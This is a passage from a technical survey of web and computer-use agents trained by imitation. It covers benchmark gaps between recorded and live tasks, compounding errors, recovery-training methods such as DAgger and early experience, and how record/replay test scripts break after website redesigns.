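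Some of the actions scored as errors were valid. Deng and colleagues treated equivalent elements on the same page as interchangeable, but they acknowledge that their test fails an agent that takes a different valid route through the site, because they have no snapshot of where that route leads. *ScribeAgent* (2024) reports that a later web agent's task success and element accuracy rose by an average of 8% when its developers addressed the limitations of the scoring. That increase is noticeable but far too small to explain the gap between step and task success.

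### The same agents on live websites

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, built Online-Mind2Web, a version of Mind2Web with 300 tasks on 136 live websites. Many of the original tasks no longer worked, so they rewrote or replaced some. At least two people judged each run. OpenAI's Operator finished 61.3% of the tasks and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 finished 56.3%, while four other agents finished between 28% and 31%.

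Developers had been reporting success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager, an older live benchmark. Xue and colleagues found that an agent that only searched Google and opened a result could solve 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks, compared with 22% of a sample from their own benchmark. The measured success rate also depends on the judge. For the same Operator runs, it was 71.8% with an automatic judge built on GPT-4o and 58.3% when the same method used a reasoning model. Online evaluation doesn't require agents to follow a single correct path, but it still requires a decision about what counts as finished.

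The six agents' average success rate fell by 31.6 points between tasks that took a person up to 5 steps and those that took 6 to 10, then by another 15.4 points for longer tasks. Compounding error may be part of the reason, but longer tasks also tend to have more requirements. More than half of Operator's errors involved filters and sorting, such as setting the wrong price range, and an agent can make such errors even on a familiar screen.

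Later in 2025, the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reported a best score of 42.3% on Online-Mind2Web, from GPT-5 running in the SeeAct agent framework. It tested only two frameworks and left out Operator, so this score doesn't mean that agents got worse. *RunAgent SuperBrowser* (2026) claims a success rate above 88% on 66 long Mind2Web tasks, compared with 8.1% for the next-best published research agent. This result is self-reported on a small set of tasks and needs independent confirmation.

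Mind2Web and Online-Mind2Web mostly tested different agents, so their scores don't show how offline and online results relate for any one model. *OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested several models both offline and online. Its offline test accepts more than one correct action at a step, so it marks fewer valid alternatives wrong. Its online test is OSWorld-Verified, a set of tasks in working desktop applications, run with a limit of 100 steps.

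| Model | Recorded steps predicted correctly | Live tasks finished |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64.8% | 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 67.0% | 5.0% |
| OpenAI's computer-use agent | 73.1% | 31.4% |
| OpenCUA-7B | 75.2% | 26.6% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 79.1% | 34.8% |

The ranking is roughly the same in both columns, so the offline score is of some use in predicting which agents finish more tasks. But OpenAI's agent is only 6 points ahead of Qwen2.5-VL-72B on recorded steps and finishes six times as many tasks, while OpenCUA-7B beats OpenAI's agent on recorded steps but finishes fewer tasks. Part of this mismatch may be because the recorded steps come from Windows and macOS, and the OpenCUA models were trained on recordings from the same collection.

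Knowing when to stop is another likely reason. OpenAI's agent predicted the final "terminate" action correctly 80% of the time, compared with 50.5% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B and 44.3% for OpenCUA-7B. Terminating is only one of about 19 steps in a recording, so it hardly affects the average step score, but an agent that stops before submitting the claim fails the task.

### Learning to copy the previous click

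A policy can also predict recorded actions well for the wrong reason. *Causal confusion* occurs when a policy relies on something that accompanies the demonstrator's actions but doesn't cause them. De Haan and colleagues identified the problem in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019). *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes such a policy as having a low loss on the recordings but performing poorly when it acts on its own.

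The misleading cue is often the previous action. Suppose an employee clicks "Next page" ten times to find an old expense claim, then opens it. She clicks "Next page" each time because the claim isn't on the current page. A policy that repeats the previous action would predict 9 of these 11 actions correctly, missing only the first "Next page" and the final click on the claim. Repeating the previous action is also easier to learn than checking the page for the claim.

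In an offline test, this policy scores 82% on that stretch of the recording. On the live site, once it clicks "Next page", it will keep clicking until it reaches the end of the list, even after passing the right claim. Collecting more recordings of people paging through claims won't help, because they all contain the same pattern.

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem, and it affects policies that receive the history as well as the current screen. Removing past actions from the input would avoid the problem, but it would also deprive a web agent of history it often needs.

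The remedies have different requirements. De Haan and colleagues have the policy act in the environment to find out which cues matter, but tested this only in simplified settings. The copycat paper's method needs only recordings. Pfrommer and colleagues vary the starting state, and tested their method on two simulated control tasks that are very different from filling in an expense form.

Xue and colleagues found that failed runs took nearly twice as many steps as successful ones for three of their six web agents, mainly because of repeated actions and unexpected pop-ups. But the number of steps doesn't show why an agent repeats an action. It might click "Save" five times because it copies its last action, or because the page gave no sign that the first click worked.

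### A model's own errors in its context

Language models have a related weakness. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) describes a test designed to separate planning (deciding what to do) from execution (carrying it out). The model is given a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. On each turn, it receives one word and adds that word's number to a running total. Because the word specifies what to do and the dictionary supplies all the necessary knowledge, a wrong answer is a failure of execution.

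All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best model tested, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation got longer. A turn counted as correct if the model added the new number properly to its previous total, so an earlier mistake didn't automatically make later turns count as mistakes.

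The falling accuracy could have come from the length of the conversation or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. With a completely correct history, accuracy was somewhat lower than at the start, which is the effect of length. It fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect they call *self-conditioning*. Because the experiment varies the number of earlier errors at a fixed turn, it is much better evidence of compounding than a plot of success against task length.

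Larger models were better at long tasks but no better at handling earlier errors. Some with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but still got worse when it contained mistakes. The researchers suggest that this happens because models are trained to produce likely continuations of a text, and after a long run of wrong sums, another wrong sum is likely.

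By contrast, the accuracy of Qwen3 models with thinking enabled, which write out their reasoning before they answer, was stable at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning rewards reasoning models for correct answers rather than likely text. Another is that the system removes their earlier reasoning from the conversation, so it can't influence later turns. Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step didn't remove the effect of earlier errors, and instructions to recheck earlier work had mixed results, partly because the models made new arithmetic errors while checking.

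Hiding older turns from ordinary models also helped, but this works because the running total contains everything the model needs. An expense agent that forgot it had already added the taxi fare might add it again. It also has to notice and correct mistakes on the form, such as wrongly picking "Mileage", rather than just ignore them, and the running-sum test doesn't measure that kind of repair.

For more realistic tasks, Sinha and colleagues read another team's notes on failed runs and looked for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes. They estimate that something like self-conditioning was involved in about 33% of failures on WebShop (a simulated shopping site), 48% on ALFWorld (a simulated household), and 20% on GAIA (tasks for general assistants). These figures are rough because, as they acknowledge, judging individual steps on such tasks is subjective.

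### Recorded actions with and without reasoning

OpenCUA is a more direct test of what recordings can teach because its dataset is large. The dataset contains 22,625 tasks that people recorded on their own computers, averaging 18.6 steps each, across more than 140 applications and 190 websites.

Wang and colleagues trained a model on actions alone, using about 27,000 recordings (including some they didn't release), and it finished only 4.4% of the tasks on OSWorld. The most comparable model trained with added reasoning, also on about 27,000 recordings, finished 18.5%. Other parts of the training method may have changed, so the reasoning may not account for the whole difference.

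People don't record their thoughts when they click, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the reasoning afterwards. For each action, it compared the screens before and after, checked whether the action was correct or redundant, and wrote an explanation that referred to the goal and the earlier steps. The OpenCUA model then learned to produce this explanation followed by the action, which is still behavioural cloning.

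The developers also let people leave their mistakes in the recordings. If someone picks "Mileage" and then corrects it, the developers don't train the model on the wrong click, but they do train it on the correction, with an explanation of what went wrong. The training data therefore includes some of the situations that follow a mistake, which error-free recordings lack.

The largest version, OpenCUA-72B, finished 45.0% of the tasks on OSWorld-Verified. But its developers used a bigger model, more human recordings and 8,000 runs by an agent built on OpenAI's o3, so human demonstrations alone didn't produce that score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 61.4% on the same test.

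The OpenCUA agents were still fragile. Wang and colleagues ran one of the smaller models 16 times on each task, with random choice turned off and only minor differences in the starting state, such as the date. A single attempt succeeded on 20.1% of tasks, while at least one of the 16 attempts succeeded on 38.6%. In runs of this model, a missed click on "Save" was enough to make an otherwise correct solution fail. Raising the limit from 50 to 100 steps only increased OpenCUA-32B's success rate from 34.1% to 34.8%, partly because most tasks need fewer than 50 steps and partly because agents often waste the extra steps in loops.

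Computer-use agents have changed since then. *OpenGCUA* (2026) describes a move towards agents that choose how to use the computer, including by running code, and gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as an example. A high score for such an agent doesn't show that it can reproduce a long series of recorded clicks, since it may have avoided most of them.

### Is the failure rate constant?

A simpler rule might describe agents' success on long tasks well enough, even if some of their mistakes result from earlier ones. Ord (2025) suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a person would need to do the task, so its success rate has a half-life. He used data from METR, a research organisation that compares agents' success on tasks with the time people need for them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded half the time on tasks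 that take a person 59 minutes, so under this rule it should succeed about a quarter of the time on tasks that take two hours.

The rule also predicts how much shorter a task must be for the agent to complete it more reliably. For 80% success, a task should be about a third as long as for 50% success, and for 99%, about a seventieth as long. METR's estimates in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) are a bit lower for 80% success, at a sixth to a quarter as long.

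Ord took the good fit as indirect evidence that a task is a chain of subtasks, any of which can ruin it, and that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes. The second inference is weaker than the first. The data show only whether a task failed, so they don't reveal mistakes that the agent repaired. If an agent made an error on 5% of steps and repaired four in five, its rate of fatal errors would be a constant 1% per step. Recovery would lengthen the half-life without changing the shape of the curve.

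Researchers have also directly observed agents recovering from errors. METR's researchers read 63 transcripts and found that newer models were much better than an early GPT-4 model at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating failed actions. Xue and colleagues saw Operator recheck a task's requirements and correct missing or wrong filters. This took time, and Operator used 2.6 times as many steps as a person on the tasks it completed. These observations show that strong agents can repair errors, but not how often they do.

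In February 2026, Ord changed his mind and concluded that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026) argues in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves of success against task length can't show this. Because tasks differ in difficulty, the overall failure rate can seem to fall with length even if it is constant within every task. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

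Running the same task more than once helps show how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent succeeds on half of all runs at a given length. Two runs of the same task will both succeed 25% of the time if every task has a 50% chance of success, but 50% of the time if half the tasks always succeed and the rest always fail. In METR's data, repeated runs agree far more often than they would if every task had the same chance of success, so the tasks differ a great deal. These differences flatten the overall curve, so success on an individual task must fall more steeply with length than the curve does.

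After allowing for this, Zhao found no evidence that the failure rate declines within a task for any model. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, the rate seems to rise, as compounding error would produce. But this result depends on assumptions that can't be verified from the data, and it doesn't persist in the newer data when the analysis uses only tasks with measured human times. A rising rate could also appear if difficulty for the agent grows faster than the time a person needs. Settling the question would require running the same task at several lengths and deliberately introducing errors, which is close to what Sinha and colleagues did with sums.

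METR's 2026 time horizons measure general-purpose models, not agents cloned from recordings, on tasks such as programming and cybersecurity. Task length is measured in human working time rather than clicks. A company can't infer from a horizon of several hours on that work how many steps of an expense form its own cloned policy can complete.

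## Teaching an agent to recover from its own mistakes

An agent cloned from clean recordings has only seen screens where everything has gone right. To learn to recover from mistakes, it needs information about the screens they lead to, and researchers have found several ways to supply it. But no training method can teach an agent to reverse an irreversible mistake, so it helps to start with the consequences of mistakes.

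### A wrong menu click and a wrong payment

The proof by Ross and colleagues of their recoverability bound contains an exact way to count what each mistake costs. Imagine a run in which the agent takes the first few steps and the demonstrator finishes the task. Handing over one step later changes only one choice, so the difference in cost between the two runs is the cost of that choice, with the demonstrator cleaning up afterwards. Adding up these differences, one step at a time, leads from a run by the demonstrator alone to a run by the agent alone:

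$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^*)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\pi^t}\big[Q_t(s,\pi)-Q_t(s,\pi^*)\big].$$

$J$ is the expected cost of a whole run, and $d_\pi^t$ is the distribution of situations the agent reaches at step $t$ of its own run. $Q_t(s,\pi)$ is the expected cost from step $t$ onwards if the agent chooses the action in situation $s$ and the demonstrator chooses every action after that. If no wrong action adds more than $u$ to the expected cost, and the agent errs at a rate of $\epsilon$ in these situations, the sum is at most $uT\epsilon$, which is the bound from earlier.

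The exact sum is more informative than the bound because mistakes differ so much in severity. Suppose a 20-step task includes one payment, and the agent has a 1% chance of error at every step. On the other 19 steps, an error is a wrong menu click that takes ten seconds to correct, so these steps add a total of 1.9 seconds to the average run. If a payment to the wrong supplier takes the finance department three hours to reverse, the payment step adds 108 seconds, or 98% of the total. The bound treats every error as if it took three hours to fix, so it gives 36 minutes instead of just under two.

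The harm a mistake does depends largely on the website. A mistaken payment is much easier to cancel on a site that holds payments for an hour than on one that sends them at once. But this harm is measured as if a competent actor takes over after the mistake, so the agent still has to learn to act like one.

### DAgger

DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation) lets the agent make its mistakes and asks the demonstrator what she would have done. On the expense form, it works like this:

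1. Train a policy on the employee's recordings by ordinary behavioural cloning.
2. Let the policy file some claims. In one of them it picks "Mileage" instead of "Taxi", and the form shows a box for distance.
3. Ask the employee for the right action on every screen the policy reached. For the mileage screen, her answer is to reopen the category menu.
4. Add these screens and answers to the existing data, retrain on everything, and return to step 2.

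In the simplest version, her answers don't affect the run. If the policy goes on to type 23.40 into the distance box, she labels the resulting screen too. After the last round, the developer keeps whichever policy did best in validation.

Early policies can reach screens that a better policy never would, and labeling those screens wastes the demonstrator's time. DAgger can therefore execute the demonstrator's action instead of the policy's with probability $\beta$, which falls from round to round. In a test on Super Mario Bros., halving $\beta$ each round got the character slightly further than letting the policy act alone from the second round on (3,030 against 2,980 units, on stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long).

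The guarantee comes from online learning, the study of predictions made in repeated rounds. In each round, the current policy determines which screens come up, and its loss is its disagreement with the demonstrator on those screens. Retraining on all the data so far means choosing the policy that would have done best in all the earlier rounds. If the loss has a suitable shape (strongly convex), the average loss over many rounds approaches $\epsilon_N$, the loss of the best single policy in hindsight. At least one round's policy must do as well as the average, so at least one has a low loss on *its own* screens. That is the error rate the recoverability bound needs, and it gives

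$$J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;J(\pi^*)+uT\epsilon_N+O(1)$$

after a number of rounds that grows roughly in proportion to $uT$.

If $u$ stays the same as tasks get longer, the extra cost is linear in $T$. Ross and colleagues expect this when the demonstrator can get back within a few steps to roughly where she would have been. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the run, $u$ grows with $T$, and the guarantee becomes quadratic again. The bound also needs $\epsilon_N$ to be small, so some available policy has to match the demonstrator on screens reached by mistake as well as on the correct ones. The theorem assumes strongly convex losses, which neural networks don't have, so it is a good reason to try DAgger on a modern web agent but doesn't guarantee the result.

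The original DAgger experiments show why the source of the data matters. In a kart-racing game like the one in Bagnell's example, extra laps by the human driver didn't help the cloned policy. Each round of DAgger added one lap of data, about 1,000 images, and its policy almost never fell off the track after 5 rounds and never did after 15. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles because the demonstrator always jumped well before reaching them. DAgger's policy learned to get free because its own runs included those situations. The gain was smaller in handwriting recognition, where a mistake changes only a small part of the next input. Accuracy per character rose from 83.6% to 85.5%.

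### Putting recoveries into the recordings

Few companies want a half-trained agent to practise on their expenses system. An alternative is to disturb the demonstrator's actions while she records. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) studies a simple version for physical control. The demonstrator chooses an action, the system executes a slightly altered one, and the recording keeps the action she intended. She then has to correct the disturbance, so the recording includes a recovery.

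Recording the intended action, rather than the one altered by noise, is important. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, training on the altered actions failed badly when the noise was large, while training on the intended ones improved performance. The researchers also keep some recordings without added noise, because otherwise the training data would contain too little of the normal path.

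On HalfCheetah, this did about as well as DAgger, although the demonstrator supplied all the data before any policy was trained. On a simulated humanoid, DAgger could do worse than plain noise because its early policies produced such poor runs. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues prove that the policy's squared error when it runs is at most proportional to the task length times its error on the mixed recordings. The proof assumes that the system and the demonstrator both behave smoothly, and that the demonstrator can steer back after a small push.

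Random noise is a worse substitute for an agent's mistakes on web pages, which don't respond smoothly to small changes in action. Small pushes to a robot produce the largest deviations in the directions where errors grow fastest, but a randomly chosen menu item is unrelated to the errors an agent tends to make. Applying this method to the web would probably require inserting plausible mistakes, such as selecting "Mileage" instead of "Taxi", and recording how the employee fixes them. OpenCUA got some of this benefit by keeping people's natural mistakes and training only on the corrections, though people and agents may not make the same mistakes.

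A person can also watch the agent and take over when it goes wrong. This variant, human-gated DAgger, needs far fewer labels, and the person does the task instead of saying what she would do on each screen. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tested a semi-automated version on a simulated robot that picks up a table leg and screws it into the table. They marked the point in each failed run where the robot needed help, reset the simulator to that point and recorded a correction. They did three rounds of 40 corrections each.

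The corrections mainly fixed basic failures, such as missed insertions. They didn't stop some policies from repeatedly lining up the leg without ever inserting it. The scripted demonstrator paused and realigned the leg according to a hidden count, but the policy saw only the last two camera frames and couldn't tell how long it had been aligning the leg. The corrections came from a demonstrator that behaved the same way, so they contained the same ambiguity. A web agent that sees only the current screen would have this problem with a "Save" button that leaves the page unchanged, because it couldn't tell whether it had already clicked, no matter how many corrections it was trained on.

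### Committing to several actions at once

Action chunking doesn't need new data. The policy predicts several actions and carries them out before taking another observation, so it makes fewer decisions, and an error has fewer chances to affect later ones.

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues give a reason why executing actions in chunks can work in stable physical systems, where an imitator's own corrections can make errors grow. Executing a chunk without new observations gives a disturbance time to fade. They prove that with long enough chunks, the error when the policy runs is at most a constant multiple of its error on the demonstrations, however long the task is. In a simulated task of hanging up a tool, with 100 demonstrations, slightly longer chunks raised the success rate considerably. The policy received the full state and the demonstrator was deterministic, so missing information could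 not easily explain the gain. On HalfCheetah, which is not stable without active control, chunking severely hurt performance.

In August 2026, Zeng and colleagues tested whether chunking helps in robotics mainly by limiting compounding error, and concluded that this usually isn't the main reason. On the table-leg task, all policies predicted 15 actions and executed between 1 and 15 of them before taking a new observation. When the scripted demonstrator's choices depended only on what the policy could observe, executing one action at a time worked best. When they added hidden pauses and habits, or used a human demonstrator, chunks of intermediate length worked best. Three other simulated tasks showed the same contrast between scripted and human demonstrators. Their explanation is that chunks keep a policy with little or no memory committed to a plan.

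If so, better memory should remove the need for action chunks, and it mostly did. With human demonstrations and 16 to 20 frames of history, policies did best when they executed only one or two actions at a time. With 1,000 scripted demonstrations that included the hidden habits, the best long-memory policy succeeded 93.2% of the time and the best short-memory policy 90.6%.

The two papers conflict less than they first appear to. With only 100 demonstrations, Zeng and colleagues found that chunks of four worked best even with the simple scripted demonstrator, which they attribute to compounding error. With 200 or more, the effect was small. Chunking can therefore limit compounding error when data is scarce and the system is stable, but with more data it seems mainly to compensate for short memory. The direct tests of compounding error covered only the table-leg task, so the relative importance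 of these two effects may differ on other tasks.

Neither paper tested web agents. An agent that already receives the whole history has less to gain from chunking, except speed. It could fill in the date, amount and cost centre in one chunk, but if the form had switched to "Mileage" just before, it would type the fare into the wrong box without noticing. Ending a chunk at any action that can change the page's fields would be safer.

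### A stronger model as the teacher

For language-model agents, the demonstrator can be another model, which makes it practical to label every turn of thousands of runs. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) used a model as the teacher for agents that fix software bugs. The students were two Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter coding model. At each turn, either the student's action or the teacher's was chosen at random and executed, with the teacher's chosen less often as training went on. The student learned to predict the teacher's action at every turn, whichever one was executed.

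The strongest alternative in their comparison was *on-policy distillation*. The student acts alone, and training moves the probabilities it gives each token towards the teacher's. This also covers the student's own mistakes, but it needs the teacher's probabilities, which developers of closed models may not provide. A weak student's early runs also tend to fail, so the teacher uses much of its compute on failing runs.

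| Student | Test | On-policy distillation | DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | SWE-bench Verified | 23.4% | 27.3% |
| 8 billion parameters | SWE-bench Verified | 26.2% | 29.8% |
| 4 billion parameters | 100 held-out training-style tasks | 16.0% | 17.0% |
| 8 billion parameters | 100 held-out training-style tasks | 16.0% | 19.0% |

DAgger was narrowly ahead in all four comparisons. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, so chance alone gives each score on it a standard error of about 2 points. On the held-out tasks, DAgger's lead with the smaller model is a single task.

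In a simpler scheme from *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025), the student starts and the teacher takes over at a random turn. The teacher continues from the state the student has reached, including any mistakes. Because the teacher's turns follow one another, the whole run can serve as one continuous training example, which saves computation. However, the later situations come from the teacher's actions, so DAgger's guarantee doesn't apply. Li and colleagues tried a similar scheme in which the student's part of the run grew during training. It beat plain cloning and was competitive with on-policy distillation.

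### Learning from outcomes without a teacher

An agent can also try a wrong action and see what happens. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) start from recorded situations and have the model propose several actions different from the demonstrator's. They then execute each action and record the result, without scoring it or labeling the new screen.

This data has two uses. In *implicit world modelling*, the model first learns to predict the next screen from the current screen and the action. It might learn, for example, that choosing "Mileage" makes a distance box appear. It then trains on the demonstrations as usual. In *self-reflection*, the model compares the outcomes and explains why the demonstrator's action was better. It then trains on the explanation followed by that action.

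They tested both on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, and WebArena-Lite, a set of tasks on realistic copies of websites. These are the percentages of tasks completed:

| Model | Test | Cloning | World modelling | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | WebShop | 41.8 | 60.2 | 52.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | WebShop | 51.6 | 56.2 | 62.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | WebShop | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | WebArena-Lite | 6.1 | 8.5 | 7.3 |
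| Qwen-2.5-7B | WebArena-Lite | 4.2 | 7.3 | 6.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | WebArena-Lite | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The WebShop gains are large. The early-experience methods did better with an eighth of the demonstrations than behaviour cloning did with all of them. WebArena-Lite has only 165 tasks, so world modelling's advantage is just four to six tasks, and all of these small models still failed more than 90% of the tasks.

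The explanations have to be based on real outcomes. When the researchers had the 8-billion-parameter Llama model explain the demonstrator's actions without trying any alternatives, its WebShop score fell from 47.3% to 25.0%. Added reasoning may have helped OpenCUA because its explanations were based on the screens before and after each action.

Neither method directly teaches the agent how to recover, because each takes one wrong step from the demonstrator's screens but doesn't include the right action to take next. The agent learns what its mistakes lead to, which may help it avoid them or work out a way back. But the scores measure only completed tasks, so they can't be used to tell how much of the gain came from repairing mistakes rather than making fewer.

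### Reinforcement learning after cloning

In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts the whole task, and training makes the actions in better-rewarded runs more likely. If the agent picks "Mileage", corrects the choice and files the right claim, the run still earns the reward. The agent can therefore learn recoveries that no demonstrator showed it.

Cloning first gives reinforcement learning enough successes to learn from. GRPO, a widely used method, runs the agent several times on the same task and compares each reward with the group's average. If every run fails and earns the same reward, the agent learns nothing from the comparison. Qwen-2.5-7B completed 0.8% of WebShop tasks before training and 51.6% after cloning. If all tasks were equally hard and only success earned a reward, all runs in a group of eight would fail 94% of the time before cloning and 0.3% of the time after.

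Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran reinforcement learning (GRPO) in WebShop, in a simulated household and on a search task, using the same settings and number of training steps from each starting point. Training was unstable and gave the worst results when it started from an untrained model. On WebShop, models that had only been cloned started at 42% to 52%, and those that had been through early experience started at 53% to 62%. Reinforcement learning sometimes narrowed the gap, but the early-experience models always finished ahead, so the kind of imitation that comes first still affects the final result.

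In the software experiments of Li and colleagues, GRPO did no better than on-policy distillation, scoring at most 23.4% and 26.2% on SWE-bench Verified. But GRPO trained on only 293 tasks, chosen to avoid groups in which every run succeeds or every run fails, while DAgger had 2,338. GRPO also started from the original student, without cloning first. The comparison therefore provides little evidence of how well reinforcement learning would work as a second stage.

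### Practising on a live website

Most of these methods were tested in games, simulators or software environments that can be reset at will. A company's live expenses system is much harder to reset.

| Method | Does the agent practise on the site? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Noise while recording | No | A demonstrator who corrects each disturbance |
| Action chunking | No | Nothing |
| DAgger | Yes | The right action for every screen reached |
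| Human takeover | Yes | A person watching the runs |
| Correction by a stronger model | Yes | A teacher that knows the task |
| Early experience | Yes, with deliberate deviations | A way back to each recorded screen |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes, in many complete runs | Resets and a reliable reward |

Labelling by hand is slow. Fifteen rounds of DAgger with ten 20-step claims in each would produce 3,000 screens, and the employee would need more than eight hours to label them at ten seconds per screen. A teacher model would save the employee that time, but it may not know that this employee's taxi fares belong under "Sales". If it labels them wrongly, the student will learn the wrong rule on its own screens as well as the recorded ones.

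Returning to an earlier screen can be just as awkward. Trying four alternatives at each of the 20 steps takes 80 deviations. If the agent can only get back by starting a new claim and repeating the recorded steps, it has to take another 760 steps to reach the right screens. One of the alternatives may also be "Submit", which would put a practice claim into the company's accounts. Zhang, Chen and colleagues note that most real environments for language agents lack reliable simulators and standard ways to reset. A test copy of the site solves much of this, but a customer can't always get one from the vendor.

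Choosing a reward is another problem for reinforcement learning, since a confirmation page doesn't show that the claim was right. If the agent is rewarded for reaching that page, training will favour any behaviour that gets it there, including submitting the wrong amount.

When an action can't be undone, practice has to stop just before it. The developer can block the final click on "Pay" and end the run there. This loses little, because the agent has hardly any recovery to learn after an irreversible payment. The useful examples are the screens just before payment, especially forms that are almost right. If the agent is about to pay with the wrong supplier selected, the correct label is to go back and change the supplier. A clean recording never contains that screen. The exact sum above shows that a small reduction in errors at this step can help more than perfect recovery from every wrong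 menu click.

### Corrections after a redesign

Suppose the agent has been through fifteen rounds of corrections when the vendor replaces the category menu with a search box. In many of its examples, the correct action is to reopen a menu that no longer exists. DAgger's $\epsilon_N$ is an average over the screens that its policies reached on the old site. On the new site, the same policy will reach different screens, and the proof does not limit its error rate there. The value of $u$ can change too. If the new version submits claims without first saving a draft, a mistake that used to take two clicks to fix might now require an email to finance.

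Some of what the agent has learned may carry over, such as checking the form after choosing a category. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested a related kind of change using BFCLv3, in which models complete tasks by calling software functions. They trained models on the standard tasks, then tested them on versions with missing functions, missing arguments or much longer contexts. The cloned Llama-3.2-3B model fell from 21.3% to 5.3%, and the version trained with self-reflection fell from 29.3% to 13.8%. Early experience still helped, but every trained model lost more than half of its success rate. The altered tasks may simply be harder, and none involved a redesigned website, so we can't directly use the size of the drop to predict performance on the expense form.

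The developer can run DAgger again on the new version of the site to collect the missing corrections. Each major redesign then requires more practice runs and labels, and the work can't start until someone notices the change.

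## Interface drift and recorded scripts

Interface drift is simplest to study in replay scripts, because a script always repeats the same recorded actions. If it worked last month and fails today, something about the site, the data or the conditions of the run has changed. Most of the evidence comes from software testers, who record scripts that click through a web application and replay them on each new version. They call it a test *failure* when a script exposes a bug, and a test *breakage* when the application works but the script no longer matches it. A recorded expense claim breaks in the same way after a redesign.

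### What can change after the recording

| What changes | Example on the expense form | What a replay script does |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | "Submit" turns green and moves to the left | Works if it finds the button by identifier or text, but may miss it if it stored coordinates |
| Page structure | A developer renames the identifier `amount` | Stops, or finds a different element, though the page looks the same to a person |
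| Order of steps | A review page appears before "Submit" | Stops on the new page because the next element isn't there |
| Content | "Ground transport" replaces "Taxi", or the form now requires a project code | Stops at the missing option, or submits a form that the site rejects |
| Conditions during the run | A pop-up covers the form, the login has expired, or a menu loads slowly | Clicks too early, or looks for the form on a login page |

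The last row isn't always drift in the strict sense, since a login can expire on a site that hasn't changed at all.

One update can combine several of these changes. *Visual Web Test Repair* (Stocco, Yandrapally and Mesbah, 2018) describes two versions of AddressBook, an open-source contacts application. In the newer version, the login button has a different HTML tag, so a script that looks for the old tag stops there. A person would notice no change, because the button looks the same and hasn't moved. Once a tester fixes the login step, the script stops again at the "First name" box, because the developers have added a page with a "Next" button before the contact form. The error message attributes the failure to the locator for "First name", but the script needs an extra click on "Next".

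### Eight applications and 1,065 breakages

The founding study of these breakages is Hammoudi's master's thesis, *Why Do Record/Replay Tests of Web Applications Break?* (2016), which also led to a conference paper with Rothermel and Tonella. She recorded tests for the first version of each of eight open-source applications, including the website manager Joomla and the business software Dolibarr. She used Selenium IDE, a browser tool that stores each step as an action, a locator and a value. She then ran the tests on the next version, noted every breakage, repaired the tests where she could and added tests for new features before moving on to the version after that.

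One update can break a test in several places, and the second problem appears only after someone has fixed the first. A study therefore has to repair the test and continue running it to find the rest.

Hammoudi built her classification from 722 breakages across 300 versions of five applications. She then checked it on three more applications, with 343 breakages across 153 versions, and every new breakage fitted an existing category. Accounts of the study give two different totals because some count only the first five applications, while others count all eight, which had 1,065 breakages across 453 versions.

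| What stopped working in the script | Share of breakages |
|---|---|
| A locator | 73.6% |
| A value, such as a menu option or a required input | 15.2% |
| The handling of a pop-up | 5.0% |
| The wait for a page to reload | 3.6% |
| The expected length of a login session | 2.6% |

Locators that used an element's attributes, such as its identifier or name, caused 44.5% of all breakages, while those that used its position on the page caused 23% and those that used its visible text caused 6%. Attributes are not necessarily the worst choice. As Adrian Colyer's blog summary points out, the study doesn't report how often the tests used each kind of locator, and a common kind will break often even if it is fairly reliable.

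The categories also describe what failed in the script, not what the developers changed. If developers insert a page and the script can't find its next button, Hammoudi counts a locator breakage. Better locators therefore wouldn't have prevented all of the 74%. Stocco and colleagues' data on 733 locator breakages in four applications give some idea of what share better locators could have prevented. In 89%, the element was still on the same page and the script needed only a new description of it. In 4.5%, the element had moved to a neighbouring page, and in 3% it was gone.

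In the same four applications, 12% of tests broke at least once when Stocco and colleagues ran them on the next release. If every release broke tests at that rate, independently of the last, half the tests would be broken after five or six releases.

### A locator that finds the wrong element

In the remaining few per cent of those 733 breakages, the locator matched a different element from the one the tester intended. For example, on the new version of AddressBook, a script that locates the "Company" box as the fifth input on the page types the company's name into "Nickname" and continues.

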